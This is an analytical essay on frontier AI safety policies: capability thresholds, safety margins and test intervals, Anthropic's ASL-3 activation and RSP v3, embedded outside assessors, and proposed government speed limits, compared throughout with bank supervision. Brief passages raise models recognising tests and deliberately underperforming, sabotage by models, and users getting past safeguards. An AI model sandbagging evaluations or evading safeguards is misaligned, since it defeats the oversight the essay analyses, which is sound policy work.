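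OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two capability levels that trigger safeguards, High and Critical. OpenAI does not release a model that reaches High until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. At Critical, it also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. Some companies are less specific about timing. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* finds that nine of the twelve frameworks include a provision on how often to evaluate models.

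### Converting compute into months

An interval measured in effective compute gets shorter in calendar time as progress speeds up. If effective compute grows by a factor *G* each year, it grows by a factor *m* in

*t* = 12 × log *m* / log *G* months.

In an example from Anthropic's current policy, training computation and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a year, so *G* is 9. A fourfold increase then takes 7.6 months. Doubling the rate of progress in the same example would fit two years' growth into one, making *G* 81. These values of *G* are illustrations, not measurements, but the second seems worth considering because METR estimates that Anthropic's progress has become 1.9 times as fast.

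The table shows how long the old sixfold margin would last in each case, and how much of that time would be left if a model passed the alarm level just after one test and the company found out at the next.

| | Ninefold growth a year | 81-fold growth a year |
|---|---|---|
| Whole sixfold margin | 9.8 months | 4.9 months |
| Left after a fourfold test interval | 2.2 months | 1.1 months |
| Left after a three-month test interval | 6.8 months | 1.9 months |

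Anthropic needed at least seven months to build its last major set of safeguards, known as ASL-3. It published its plans in October 2024, when its teams were already at work, and put the safeguards into effect in May 2025, 20 months after its first policy defined ASL-3. So even the most favorable case in the table, 6.8 months, is slightly too short for a company that starts building when the warning comes.

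The next rung, protecting model weights from hackers backed by governments, is much harder to reach. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026), Holden Karnofsky, who led the 2026 rewrite of Anthropic's policy, saw no plausible way to do it within two years except by pausing AI development, possibly for years, or by restricting the use of models so severely that the effect would be similar. At ninefold annual growth, two years' warning would require an 81-fold margin. An alarm set that low would go off for models far weaker than the ones that cause the concern, and the company would have to defend a very expensive project based on a distant forecast.

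A developer can avoid much of this problem by starting to build safeguards before any alarm. Anthropic did this for ASL-3, which is the main reason the safeguards were ready when it wanted them.

### Why a test cannot set an upper limit

These calculations assume that a test reveals what a model can do. A success shows that the model has an ability, at least under the test conditions, but a failure is much weaker evidence that the model lacks it.

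This is partly because a short test can miss a low success rate that an attacker with many attempts could exploit. Testers can reduce this risk by running more attempts.

If a tester uses the model badly, more attempts do not help, but better instructions, tools or finetuning may bring out an ability that the test missed. Anthropic found in its 2024 review that some of its evaluations had left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or choosing the best of several answers. Google DeepMind warns that outsiders may put far more effort into drawing out dangerous abilities than the company puts into testing for them. For AI research abilities, though, it doubts that anyone will try much harder than its own staff.

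A model might also recognize a test and deliberately do badly. Anthropic acknowledges in its policy that models may become better at detecting and manipulating tests. This is one reason the company does not guarantee that it can always make a strong case against sabotage by its models.

All of this reduces the safety margin. If an outsider's better methods are worth a threefold increase in effective compute, a sixfold margin shrinks to twofold. If effective compute grows ninefold a year, that margin lasts 3.8 months instead of 9.8, even if the developer tests every day.

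Tests can still support a judgment that a model is safe, especially when it fails easy tasks that any dangerous use would require. That argument weakens as models improve. Once a model passes all the easy tests, the developer can no longer use them as evidence that it is safe, although passing them doesn't necessarily show that it is dangerous.

### Safeguards without proof of danger: ASL-3 in May 2025

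Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards even though it had not determined whether the model was capable enough to need them, according to the company's *Activating ASL3 protections*. The ability in question was helping people with basic technical training to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

Anthropic's policy already covered this case. The company had to apply the higher standard if a model reached the threshold, or if it had *not yet determined* that the model was sufficiently far below it. An ordinary trigger takes effect only when someone shows that the measured value has crossed a line. Anthropic's policy reverses this burden of proof, so missing evidence leads to more protection. The FDIC did the opposite in October 2023, when it let Republic First continue based on the bank's own statement that it would not have to sell its bonds. Under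 a reversed burden of proof, the bank would have had to prove this before the FDIC stopped looking for a buyer.

The reversal saved a lot of time. Nine months after the activation, Karnofsky wrote that Anthropic still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high, despite a well-funded randomized trial. Anthropic (2026) explains in its announcement of the 2026 policy that more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. A trigger that required proof would therefore have left Anthropic's models without the safeguards for at least nine months. Proof might never have been available for a current model, because each result would describe a model that the company had already replaced.

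ASL-3 has two parts. In the first, separate AI systems called classifiers check requests and answers as they appear and block a narrow range of material about weapons. The second consists of more than 100 security controls against theft of the model's weights, including a rule that two people must authorize access to them.

Anthropic limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold its model weights, which makes it harder for an intruder to copy them in a single night. If the weights take up one terabyte, copying them takes about 28 hours at 10 megabytes a second and more than 11 days at one megabyte a second. The limit gives the security team more time to notice an intruder and cut the connection, though it does not keep intruders out. Anthropic described its first limits as preliminary and planned to tighten them.

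Anthropic described the classifiers' extra computation as "moderate" and warned that they might block some legitimate questions. Much of the burden was staff time. Karnofsky says teams across the company had to connect the classifiers to its products, handle complaints, decide which customers to exempt and persuade partners to apply the same rules. He is unsure the result was worth the effort, and worries that focusing on theft of the model weights distracted from routine security. Even so, Anthropic called the overall burden reasonable.

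If the model was harmless, the early activation of safeguards was a long and fairly expensive false alarm. But it did less damage than a false alarm usually does at a bank, because customers had no reason to leave and Anthropic could remove the safeguards if later evidence showed they were unnecessary.

Anthropic also made its ASL-3 security standard easier to meet. On May 14, the same month it activated the standard, it excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers the standard had to stop. It argued that the main danger came from large numbers of users getting around the safeguards, and that the few employees able to steal the weights added little to it. That may be right, but Anthropic could redefine the standard just before activating it, and PCA does not give banks that freedom.

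OpenAI faced a similar decision in August 2026. Its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that, after a few days of tests, the company could not rule out Critical cyber abilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* concluded 25 days later that the model did meet the Critical threshold, whereas Anthropic's question about biology was still open after nine months. OpenAI probably reached an answer sooner because a tester can see directly whether a model has broken into a computer, but not whether its advice would help a novice make a weapon.

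In *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, Constantin (2026) puts the compute overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%. OpenAI was already rewriting its framework two weeks before it reached its conclusion about Astra.

### Promised safeguards

ASL-3 was ready in time partly because Anthropic had described it long before any model needed it. The company had said less about ASL-4. According to *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, it promised in 2023 to define each level by the time it reached the previous one. It withdrew that promise in March 2025, two months before activating ASL-3, arguing that dangerous abilities do not emerge in distinct groups.

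*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) found the same gap across the industry. It scored the twelve frameworks in December 2025 against 65 criteria, many adapted from aviation, nuclear power and other dangerous industries. Anthropic came first with 34%, Cohere came last with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted all the best practices found among its competitors would have scored 54%.

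Their objection about speed is that dangerous abilities may appear unexpectedly, before adequate safeguards exist. They therefore want thresholds with safety margins, safeguards specified in advance and a commitment to pause if the safeguards are not ready. Most companies instead promise to develop safeguards later, and use phrases like "may consider" for serious steps such as a pause. If a model then passes a threshold suddenly, the company has to design, build and test its response while the danger already exists.

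The scores are low partly because the standard is demanding for a young field. The assessment also measures what companies have written down, and they may do more or less than that. OpenAI's experience with Astra shows that a company can act quickly under a framework that scores poorly. But outsiders have little other evidence of whether a company could handle a jump.

Companies have some reason to wait before choosing the details of their safeguards. Google DeepMind argues that it cannot always anticipate which safeguards will suit models beyond the current frontier, so it may choose them when a model reaches the relevant level. A detailed plan written in 2023 might have prepared for the wrong attack. But the time needed to choose a safeguard then becomes part of the response time. A company could reduce this delay by building general defenses early, such as secure computers and monitoring,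 and leaving only the details for later.

### Version 3 and the end of the pause pledge

A promise to pause can make up for a small safety margin. In the time condition, stopping training sets *v* to zero, which can give even a slow response enough time. Anthropic's original policy committed it to pause training or delay release if its models became too capable for its safeguards. The February 2026 version removed that general commitment.

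The old pledge had exceptions. The first policy allowed for an extreme emergency, such as a reckless competitor about to cause a global catastrophe. Under the second, which went further, Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent ones, provided Anthropic acknowledged the danger and pressed the US government to act.

Version 3 separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic still commits to keeping the ASL-3 protections itself. Security strong enough to stop governments from stealing model weights is now mainly a recommendation to the industry. Anthropic also publishes a roadmap of nonbinding safety goals, which it will grade in public.

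Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations involving a "highly capable" model. In the first, it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. In the second, its own safeguards fall short and it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models have good ones. It also says it remains free to pause at any other time.

A model counts as highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's research staff at a competitive cost, or if AI progress has doubled in speed and automated research is plausibly a major reason. The margin of error around METR's estimate for Anthropic spans that threshold, so the estimate cannot show whether the company has reached it.

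#### Why Anthropic changed the policy

Anthropic's main argument is that if it stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do useful safety research. One executive told *TIME* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The company had also hoped that a model crossing a threshold would persuade governments to act, but the evidence was too ambiguous and governments moved slowly.

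Karnofsky says that declaring a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds would have obliged Anthropic to pause or slow down, which would have greatly harmed the company. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models lacked the relevant abilities, though he doesn't think the company made unreasonable decisions. Such pressure is a concern for any ladder. Republic First's examiners faced a similar problem, but the pressure is greater when a company judges itself.

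#### What the critics answered

Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, argue that dropping the pledge to pause makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. They also argue that a pause would have been a credible warning to everyone else, unlike a published report. They worry that other companies will weaken their promises without publishing reports like Anthropic's new ones. On balance, though, they prefer an honest policy to a pledge they doubted Anthropic would ever have kept.

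Mowshowitz is harsher in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He accepts that it was better to abandon the pledge openly than to break it later, but thinks that Anthropic broke promises people had relied on, and that this will make it harder for companies and governments to trust one another. In an online discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one critic objects that a company has not committed to pause if it can change the commitment at any time. Karnofsky replies that a new kind of policy was always likely to change fundamentally, and that people who treated it as unbreakable made it harder to correct mistakes.

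The critics are right that the policy no longer has a general rule for stopping when safeguards are late. It is unclear how much protection the old rule gave, since Anthropic never had to use it at a level where stopping would have been very costly. A voluntary pledge is most likely to fail at that level, because no legal deadline like PCA's limits how long the company can wait.

Karnofsky also predicted that no frontier company would pause or slow down significantly on its own because of such a policy. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports that by December 2026 OpenAI had paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety and security. So a company may pause despite the competitive disadvantage, which OpenAI acknowledged. OpenAI's framework may have caused the pause, since its Critical level already called for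 safeguards during development, but the company's leaders might have paused anyway.

OpenAI had proposed a more regular checkpoint two months earlier. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. The decision to continue would then fall within the stage of training where small models have shown some of the most abrupt gains. OpenAI was still developing a framework to put the idea into practice.

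### Outside assessors inside the companies

Ordinary outside review is slow. Anthropic asks external reviewers to comment on a Risk Report within 30 days of receiving it, and the published report may describe the company's models as they stood up to 30 days earlier. Together, these periods can reach 60 days, in which effective compute would more than double if it grew 81-fold a year. Anthropic requires external review only if the report covers a highly capable model and leaves out important information, or if the trust that helps oversee the company asks for a review.

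In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outside assessors work inside the companies. On October 15, in *An update on independent evaluators*, Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's, and compared them to the examiners who work inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI announced assessments by Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

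Assessors with this kind of access could begin work before a model is released, and perhaps before its training ends. They could ask staff about a strange result the same day and check whether a test had drawn out the model's full ability. METR's review of the July models took almost four months, and Anthropic's best score would rise by about nine points in that time. If an embedded assessor could raise a concern within two weeks, the score would rise by about one point before then.

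That would shorten only the first part of the response time. The assessors cannot order a company to stop training, and their presence does not help it build defenses against state hackers any faster. They also cannot prove that a model lacks an ability, although they may find mistakes that the company's own testers missed.

Bank examiners have far more power than these assessors, but it was not enough at Silicon Valley Bank. An AI assessor who finds a problem has to persuade the company to act or, if it refuses, warn the public. OpenAI's right to ask for a delay could matter most when the assessor wants to warn the public, because a warning about a fast-improving model is much less useful after a few weeks.

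## Proposed government ladders for AI that respond to the pace of progress

Embedded assessors can warn an AI company but cannot make it stop, whereas a government could if a law gave it the power. Several proposals from 2026 would tie a company's obligations to how fast AI is improving as well as to what its models can do, so that the rules become stricter as faster progress leaves less time to respond.

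### Safety requirements modeled on bank capital

Under Basel III, the international bank rules that followed the 2008 crisis, a bank with riskier assets needs more capital. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) proposes a similar system in which riskier AI models need more testing and tighter controls. The system would start with the models companies use internally, which are often their most capable and face the fewest rules.

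The system relies on three measures. *Effective compute-at-risk* estimates how much damage a model could do if it pursued goals its developers did not intend:

compute-at-risk = *C* × *A* × *R*,

where *C* is the effective compute used in training, *A* is the model's autonomy and *R* is its reach, meaning the share of users and other systems it could affect. Autonomy and reach run from 0 to 1, where 1 stands for the most autonomous and the most widely used model in the industry. A powerful model in a sealed environment would score almost zero, so Mehta sets a minimum value of *R* for such models, because a company can connect one to other systems quickly.

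*Cumulative red-team hours* are the total time experts have spent attacking the model to expose its faults. An hour counts for less if the tester works for the company or has limited access to the model. The *alignment robustness score*, from 0 to 1, measures how consistently the model behaves safely under attack and on long, unfamiliar tasks.

Mehta's worked example is Model X, a hypothetical research agent that about 400 researchers use inside a large AI company. The thresholds are illustrative.

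| Measure | Calculation | Result | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute-at-risk, best estimate | 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> × 0.70 × 0.15 | 3.15 × 10<sup>25</sup> | Strictest tier starts at 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> |
| Compute-at-risk, high estimate | 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> × 0.85 × 0.25 | 6.4 × 10<sup>25</sup> | Strictest tier starts at 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> |
| Red-team hours, company's own team | 1,200 × 0.3 × 1.0 | 360 | |
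| Red-team hours, outside contractor | 400 × 0.7 × 0.7 | 196 | |
| Red-team hours, government institute | 80 × 1.0 × 0.4 | 32 | |
| Red-team hours, total | | 588 | At least 1,000 |
| Robustness score | | 0.62 | At least 0.75 |

The company has disclosed only some of the tools the agent can use, so the regulator relies on the high estimate, which puts Model X in the strictest tier. Mehta wants companies that withhold information to face stricter rules. In this example, though, uncertainty about the model's reach matters more than uncertainty about its tools. If full disclosure fixed autonomy at 0.70 but reach could still be as high as 0.25, the result would be 5.25 × 10<sup>25</sup>, still in the strictest tier.

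Model X also fails the other two tests. It may now write to outside systems only if they are on an approved list, and it loses access to the pipeline that feeds the company's production software. The company cannot give it new users or tools until an independent evaluation is complete.

The model is 412 weighted hours short of the testing requirement. Because the government institute has limited access, its hours have a weight of 0.4, so it would need 1,030 hours to close the gap, compared with 412 if it had full access. For ten outside testers working 40 hours a week, full access would therefore shorten the response time from about two and a half weeks to about one.

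Companies would try to improve these numbers without reducing the danger. Banks have done this with risk-weighted assets by choosing favorable assumptions in their own models. Under the latest Basel rules, a bank using its own models cannot count its risk-weighted assets as less than 72.5% of what the standard method gives. Mehta suggests scoring autonomy and reach with standard tables, publishing both the company's figure and the standard one, and using outside audits.

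### A slow average and a fast alarm

The requirements would also depend on how fast the whole industry is moving. Mehta's Capability Surge Index tracks recent growth in compute-at-risk at the most important AI companies, how steeply scores are rising on standard tests of AI agents, and whether models have crossed capability thresholds announced in advance. The requirements tighten when the index rises and relax when progress slows. Officials would have to respond to the index in public, but they could decide to change nothing. Bank regulators make similar use of a measure of lending relative to the size of the economy.

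The autonomy and reach scores could miss the surge that the index is meant to detect, because they are measured relative to the industry's leader. If every company's agents became twice as autonomous in a year, the leader would still score 1 and the others would keep their old scores. Any rise in the index would then come only from the computation used in training and the test results.

It is harder to decide how abruptly the requirements should tighten. Mehta prefers gradual, predictable steps. If strict rules begin at a known milestone, companies may race to pass it early or hide how close they are. If the rules are based on an average over recent weeks or quarters, companies have less to gain from timing a single release.

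But averages respond slowly to sudden change. Suppose the best models gain 1.25 points a month on a test of general ability, and the requirements tighten when the six-month average reaches 2 points a month. If the pace suddenly doubles to 2.5, the average takes more than three and a half months to reach 2, during which the models gain another nine points.

Mehta therefore combines two triggers. The averages set the base requirement, and the controls tighten at once if a model crosses a danger threshold in a capability test. The second trigger restores the speed, but it also brings back companies' incentive to postpone tests or run them badly, which the averages were supposed to remove. Combining the triggers limits this problem to a few tests, so it is important that someone other than the companies decides when and how to run them.

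Mehta also proposes a government clearinghouse that would pass reports of dangerous abilities and security breaches to standing groups of experts, with instructions prepared in advance. This should cut the time spent deciding who acts and how. The clearinghouse could also notice patterns that no single company can see, such as the same trick getting past the safeguards of two companies' models. The system would begin as a voluntary pilot because neither of the US agencies Mehta has in mind can currently require such reports.

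### What bank regulators have and AI regulators lack

Mehta concedes that the comparison with banking breaks down in four places.

An auditor can check a bank's capital against its assets and debts, but no comparable accounting identity ties an AI model's ability to other numbers. This difference may matter less than it seems, since Republic First's books balanced even though its capital ratio left out more than $500 million of losses.

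AI risk also has no market price. Investors and lenders constantly reassess a bank, and Silicon Valley Bank's shares fell for a year before the run. Anthropic now has publicly traded shares, but their price mostly reflects the profits investors expect, and those investors wouldn't bear most of the harm if someone used a model to attack a hospital.

AI capabilities change over weeks to quarters, whereas credit booms last years, so AI supervisors have less time to form a judgment. AI also has no lender of last resort. Banks that survived runs in March 2023 did so by borrowing, partly from the Federal Reserve, but no institution can supply a comparable remedy after a dangerous model spreads, so precautions have to work the first time.

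Mehta also raises the objection that the three measures are "estimates layered on estimates" and could create false confidence. The paper proposes testing and correcting them in exercises before relying on them. That is sensible, since nobody yet knows whether a model scoring 0.74 on robustness is more dangerous than one scoring 0.76, but it means the system is further from use than its formulas suggest.

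### An alarm for unusually fast progress

A simpler design uses the rate of improvement itself as the trigger. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) look for minimum thresholds that would apply to every company and that outsiders could check. They base the threshold for cyberattacks on expected harm. They tried to do the same for biological weapons but found too little evidence to justify a number.

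Automated AI research needs a different approach because it could make many other dangers worse by speeding up the arrival of new abilities, rather than leading to one particular kind of harm. Anterola and colleagues therefore propose to measure progress, fit a baseline trend and check whether a new model breaks it.

How well this works depends on how large a break from the trend must be, and how long it must last, to count. For example, an alarm might go off when models improve at least five times as fast as the baseline over at least three months. If the baseline is 15 points a year, or 1.25 a month, models would have to gain an average of at least 6.25 points a month to set it off.

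The table gives the pace of progress as a multiple of the baseline in two hypothetical cases. In the first, a company releases an unusually good model and the best score rises by 7 points in a month, partly because of measurement error, then by 0.5 and 1 point in the next two months. In the second, progress speeds up to 8 points a month and stays there.

| Month | One big release, past month | One big release, past three months | Lasting speedup, past month | Lasting speedup, past three months |
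|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.6 | 2.5 | 6.4 | 2.8 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 2.3 | 6.4 | 4.6 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 2.3 | 6.4 | 6.4 |

After one month the two cases look almost the same, so an alarm based on a single month would go off in both. An alarm based on three months would not go off for the big release, but it would detect the lasting speedup only at the end of the third month. By then the models have gained 24 points, which used to take more than a year and a half.

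Some of that delay is unavoidable with these settings. Progress at five times the baseline for three months amounts to 15 months of ordinary progress, so the alarm cannot go off before that much has happened. If a ladder's rungs are 12 months of ordinary progress apart, a model will already have skipped one by then.

The alarm would also miss a large speedup that stayed below its threshold. If progress became four times as fast and stayed that way, a rung that used to last 12 months would last three, and the alarm would not go off. METR's estimate for Anthropic, 1.9 times the earlier pace, is far below the threshold. A lower threshold would catch these cases but produce more false alarms, especially when scores are uncertain by a point or more.

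The baseline needs a fixed date as well. If the pace doubles every year and regulators compare the latest three months with the year before them, the ratio will always be about 1.5, even after three years, when progress is eight times as fast as at the start.

### Continuous supervision

How quickly any of these triggers works depends on how quickly people collect the information and act on it. Wills argues in *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers* that governments should supervise AI companies continuously, as they do banks. A law would forbid certain activities, such as training a model with more than a set amount of computation, unless the company accepts supervision. Supervisors could then read internal documents, attend meetings, interview staff and learn about models the company has not announced.

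They would also have wide discretion over what to do. They could begin with informal advice and later delay a release, require changes to a model or revoke a company's license. Wills thinks this suits a technology whose most serious risks are still speculative. The government can build expertise now without writing rigid rules that soon go out of date.

Suppose a company reports to its regulator every three months, and the regulator takes a month to study the report and two more to choose a measure. If a model changes just after one report, the regulator might not act until six months later. A supervisor inside the company might notice the change within two weeks and act two weeks after that, which would cut the delay to about a month.

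The two weeks for deciding in that example are doubtful. Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors had all of these powers, but they spent almost seven months on a memorandum they never finished. Discretion also produces uneven results, as it did after 2008, when some bank examiners were strict and others lenient. Continuous supervision should reliably shorten the time needed to notice a problem, but whether it also speeds up decisions depends on the supervisors and on what the law requires them to do.

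Staffing is another difficulty. Supervisors have to understand the technology as well as the companies' own staff do, but people with that knowledge can earn far more in the private sector. Wills hopes that public service and the power to make important decisions will attract enough of them. The pay gap also makes officials more likely to become too deferential to the industry they oversee, a problem known as capture. An official who relies on a company's engineers to explain a test result, and might like to work with them one day, may find it hard to order a halt.

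Supervisors can also be too aggressive, or use their discretion arbitrarily and leave companies unsure how to comply. Their files would be an attractive target for hackers. Mehta adds that a government could use safety reports to spy on companies' abilities or punish those that fall out of favor. To prevent this, Mehta proposes legal limits on how the data is used and an expiry date for the powers. Wills thinks careful design can keep these problems manageable, and that none of them outweighs the benefits.

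Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, points to a problem that better staffing would not solve: if AI systems build their own successors quickly, even experts inside the company may be unable to tell whether the work is proceeding safely.

### Putting a limit on speed

A ladder that only reacts takes the pace of progress as given and tries to respond in time. A legal speed limit would change the pace. The time condition requires *g/v* to be larger than *R*, so a government that knows the distance between rungs and the response time can work out the fastest safe pace:

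*v* < *g/R*.

If rungs are 15 points apart and a response takes nine months, the limit on the pace of progress is 20 points a year. Anthropic's recent pace of about 29 points a year would exceed that limit, while the industry's earlier trend of 15 would not. If the response is security against government hackers and takes at least two years, the limit falls to at most 7.5 points a year.

Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* proposes that each company judge for itself how fast it could advance safely with its current procedures. The company would promise not to go faster, unless this limit would make it fall behind a less cautious competitor. A law could apply the limit to the competitor too.

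The Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act is the first bill in Congress to attempt this. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released a discussion draft on December 2, 2026, Targeted News Service reported. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) explains that the draft would let CAISI, a US government center for AI testing and standards, require companies to "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on the resources they put into development. CAISI could also require a set level of human oversight, which would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research.

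The draft also contains a reactive ladder. Government evaluators inside the companies would test models before anyone used them, even internally. The commerce secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. In an outline published two weeks earlier, the sponsors also promised emergency authority to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger" (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

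PCA limits a bank's growth too, but only once the bank is undercapitalized. A speed limit can apply before any model has failed a test, which helps when a company's tests are unreliable or its safeguards take years to build. But under the draft, CAISI would have to decide whether to set a limit and how strict to make it, so it could wait too long, as bank regulators have.

#### A waiting period between models

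In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), called for slower progress so that work on preventing risks could keep up. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, outlined principles for a law, including speed limits on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems. Amodei still considers a pause neither feasible nor desirable.

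Anthropic has adopted a small version of the idea. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, the company will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one, while Amodei proposes that the law require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Anthropic is also delaying the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks.

A waiting period can be enforced without measuring what a model can do, and it has the most effect when progress is fastest. Claude Opus 4.6 followed Opus 4.5 by about 75 days. Adding 14 days to that cycle would lengthen it by about a fifth, and adding 60 to 90 would roughly double it. If AI systems cut the cycle to 20 days, a 90-day wait would still keep new models at least 110 days apart. The actual delay would be shorter, because the company could keep working with its older models during the wait. A waiting period also does not limit how much better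 each new model is.

#### The case against a speed limit

A limit on AI models' abilities needs a number that officials can defend against a company's lawyers. Even METR's estimate of how much progress at Anthropic has sped up depends heavily on the method of analysis. Companies would also have a reason to make their models look weaker in tests.

A company cannot be sure how capable a model will be before training it, so it could break the speed limit by accident. Some abilities in small models appeared over a span of 1% or less of a training run, too quickly for a test midway through training to catch them. The company could hold back a model that turned out too capable, but the model would already exist, and someone could steal it. A speed limit is therefore better at slowing the average pace than at preventing a single jump.

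Computation is easier to measure than what AI models can do. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies disclose how they use computation, that auditors check the disclosures, and that companies shift computation from improving models to serving customers and safety research. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", a runaway acceleration of AI progress, by a year. They consider that delay too short on its own and would use it to put a more durable policy in place.

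Leicht warns that companies could easily game limits on resources, for instance by relabeling work on new abilities as safety research. Better algorithms also get more out of the same computation. If training computation and algorithmic efficiency each triple every year, as in Anthropic's example, freezing training computation would still let effective compute triple each year, so a sixfold safety margin would last about 20 months instead of 10.

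Slowing AI progress also delays its benefits, such as new treatments for disease. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* accepts this drawback but still finds a strong case for at least gaining the ability to slow down, in case the evidence of danger gets stronger. It treats the feasibility of restraint as a harder question.

Foreign competition is a large part of that question, because a US law would not bind Chinese companies. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) argues that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, which learn from American models and could steal American companies' methods. But this would help only while Chinese companies still depended on American advances. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress,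 far longer than the American lead over China, and so probably requires an international agreement. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible to allow time to reach one.

Hashim and colleagues report that the SAFE AI Act draft would let the commerce secretary issue emergency halts almost immediately, but that most other measures would take effect only 18 months after the bill becomes law. If METR's time horizons keep doubling every 129 days, AI models will by then be able to complete tasks about 19 times as long as when the bill became law.

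## Which ladder designs still work after a sudden jump

Even a speed limit cannot rule out a single large jump in AI ability, so a ladder also has to work after one. How well it works then depends on how long the weakness was visible, what the official trigger did, how much time was left once the failure began, and which measures were still available. The table compares the cases on these points and adds Credit Suisse, one of Switzerland's two large global banks, which collapsed in the same month as Silicon Valley Bank.

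| Case | Weakness visible | Official trigger | Time left | Measures available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silicon Valley Bank | At least 7 months | Never moved | Under 2 days | Closing the bank, guaranteeing deposits |
| First Republic | More than 8 months | Never moved | 52 days | Lending, finding a buyer |
| Republic First | 28 months | Fell to the lowest category in one step | 1 day | A sale already in preparation |
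| Credit Suisse | At least 6 months | Never moved | 4 days | A merger, or a prepared restructuring |
| Claude models in cybersecurity tests | Nobody noticed the open connection | None existed for it | None before the first break-in | Disconnecting the computers |
| Skills in small Pythia models | No early sign found | Jumped with the skill | Under 1% of the training run | Pausing the run |

The weakness was visible at all four banks for at least half a year, so an earlier trigger based on a better measure could have helped. It would have done little for the small AI models, because researchers found nothing to measure before the jump.

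First Republic failed despite 52 days of warning, while Anthropic had none but could still stop further break-ins by disconnecting its computers. A ladder therefore needs an intervention that works in the time available, and some designs provide one more reliably than others.

| Design | Sudden change in condition | Sudden change in measurement | Sudden trigger of a slow weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
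| More rungs | No help, the jump crosses them all | No help, they share the faulty measure | No help unless a rung tracks the weakness |
| Earlier triggers | Help if something measurable changes first | Help if they use a better measure | Help while the weakness builds |
| Wider safety margin | Works up to the size of jump it allows for | Works up to that size, at a high price | Helps only if it covers the weakness |
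| Rate-of-change trigger | Fires after the jump | Fires on the last day | Catches a weakness that grows fast |
| Power to skip rungs | Works if a strong, fast measure is ready | Works if officials trust other evidence | Works before the outside event, rarely after |
| Automatic halt | Works if stopping is safe and measurement is frequent | Fires as late as the measure does | Can contain the harm, or start a run |
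| Strict safeguards by default | Work up to their own strength | Work, because they need no alarm | Work if they cover the weakness |
| Speed limit | Lowers the average pace, cannot prevent a jump | Works only on something visible, such as computation | Slows the build-up |
| Prepared final step | Limits the damage if it is fast enough | Limits the damage once someone sees the problem | Limits the damage if it fits the problem |

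Adding rungs to a ladder does not necessarily give more time to respond to a sudden jump. Suppose danger begins at 30 points on some test and the only trigger is at 15. A model at 14 points jumps by ten to 24. If it then gains 1.25 points a month, it will reach the danger level in just under five months. Extra triggers at 17, 19, 21 and 23 would not give the developer more time, because the jump would cross them all at once. A trigger at 5 points would help by starting the work sooner, but the developer could get the same benefit by moving the existing trigger there.

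Republic First skipped two PCA rungs in a single write-down, and adding rungs between them would only have meant that it skipped more. More rungs can even make gradual change harder to handle, because halving the distance between rungs halves the time spent on each.

The power to skip rungs is more useful, because an overseer who sees a jump can go straight to the strictest measure. Bank regulators already have much of this power, and the FDIC used some of it when it cut First Republic's liquidity rating from 1 to 4 in one step. But skipping rungs saves only the time the milder measures would have taken, so if the strictest measure takes six months to build, the overseer still has to wait six months for it.

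### How wide a safety margin has to be

Let *M* be the safety margin and *J* the largest plausible jump. As in the time condition, *v* is the speed of change, here in points per month, and *R* is the response time in months, including the wait for the next test.

In the worst case, the jump comes just as the model reaches the alarm. By the time the response takes effect, the model has passed the alarm by *J* points from the jump and *v* × *R* points from ordinary progress. It stays out of danger only if

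*M* ≥ *v* × *R* + *J*.

If outsiders can draw more ability out of a model than the developer's tests do, the developer also has to add that difference. The same rule works for a bank, except that capital falls toward zero instead of ability rising.

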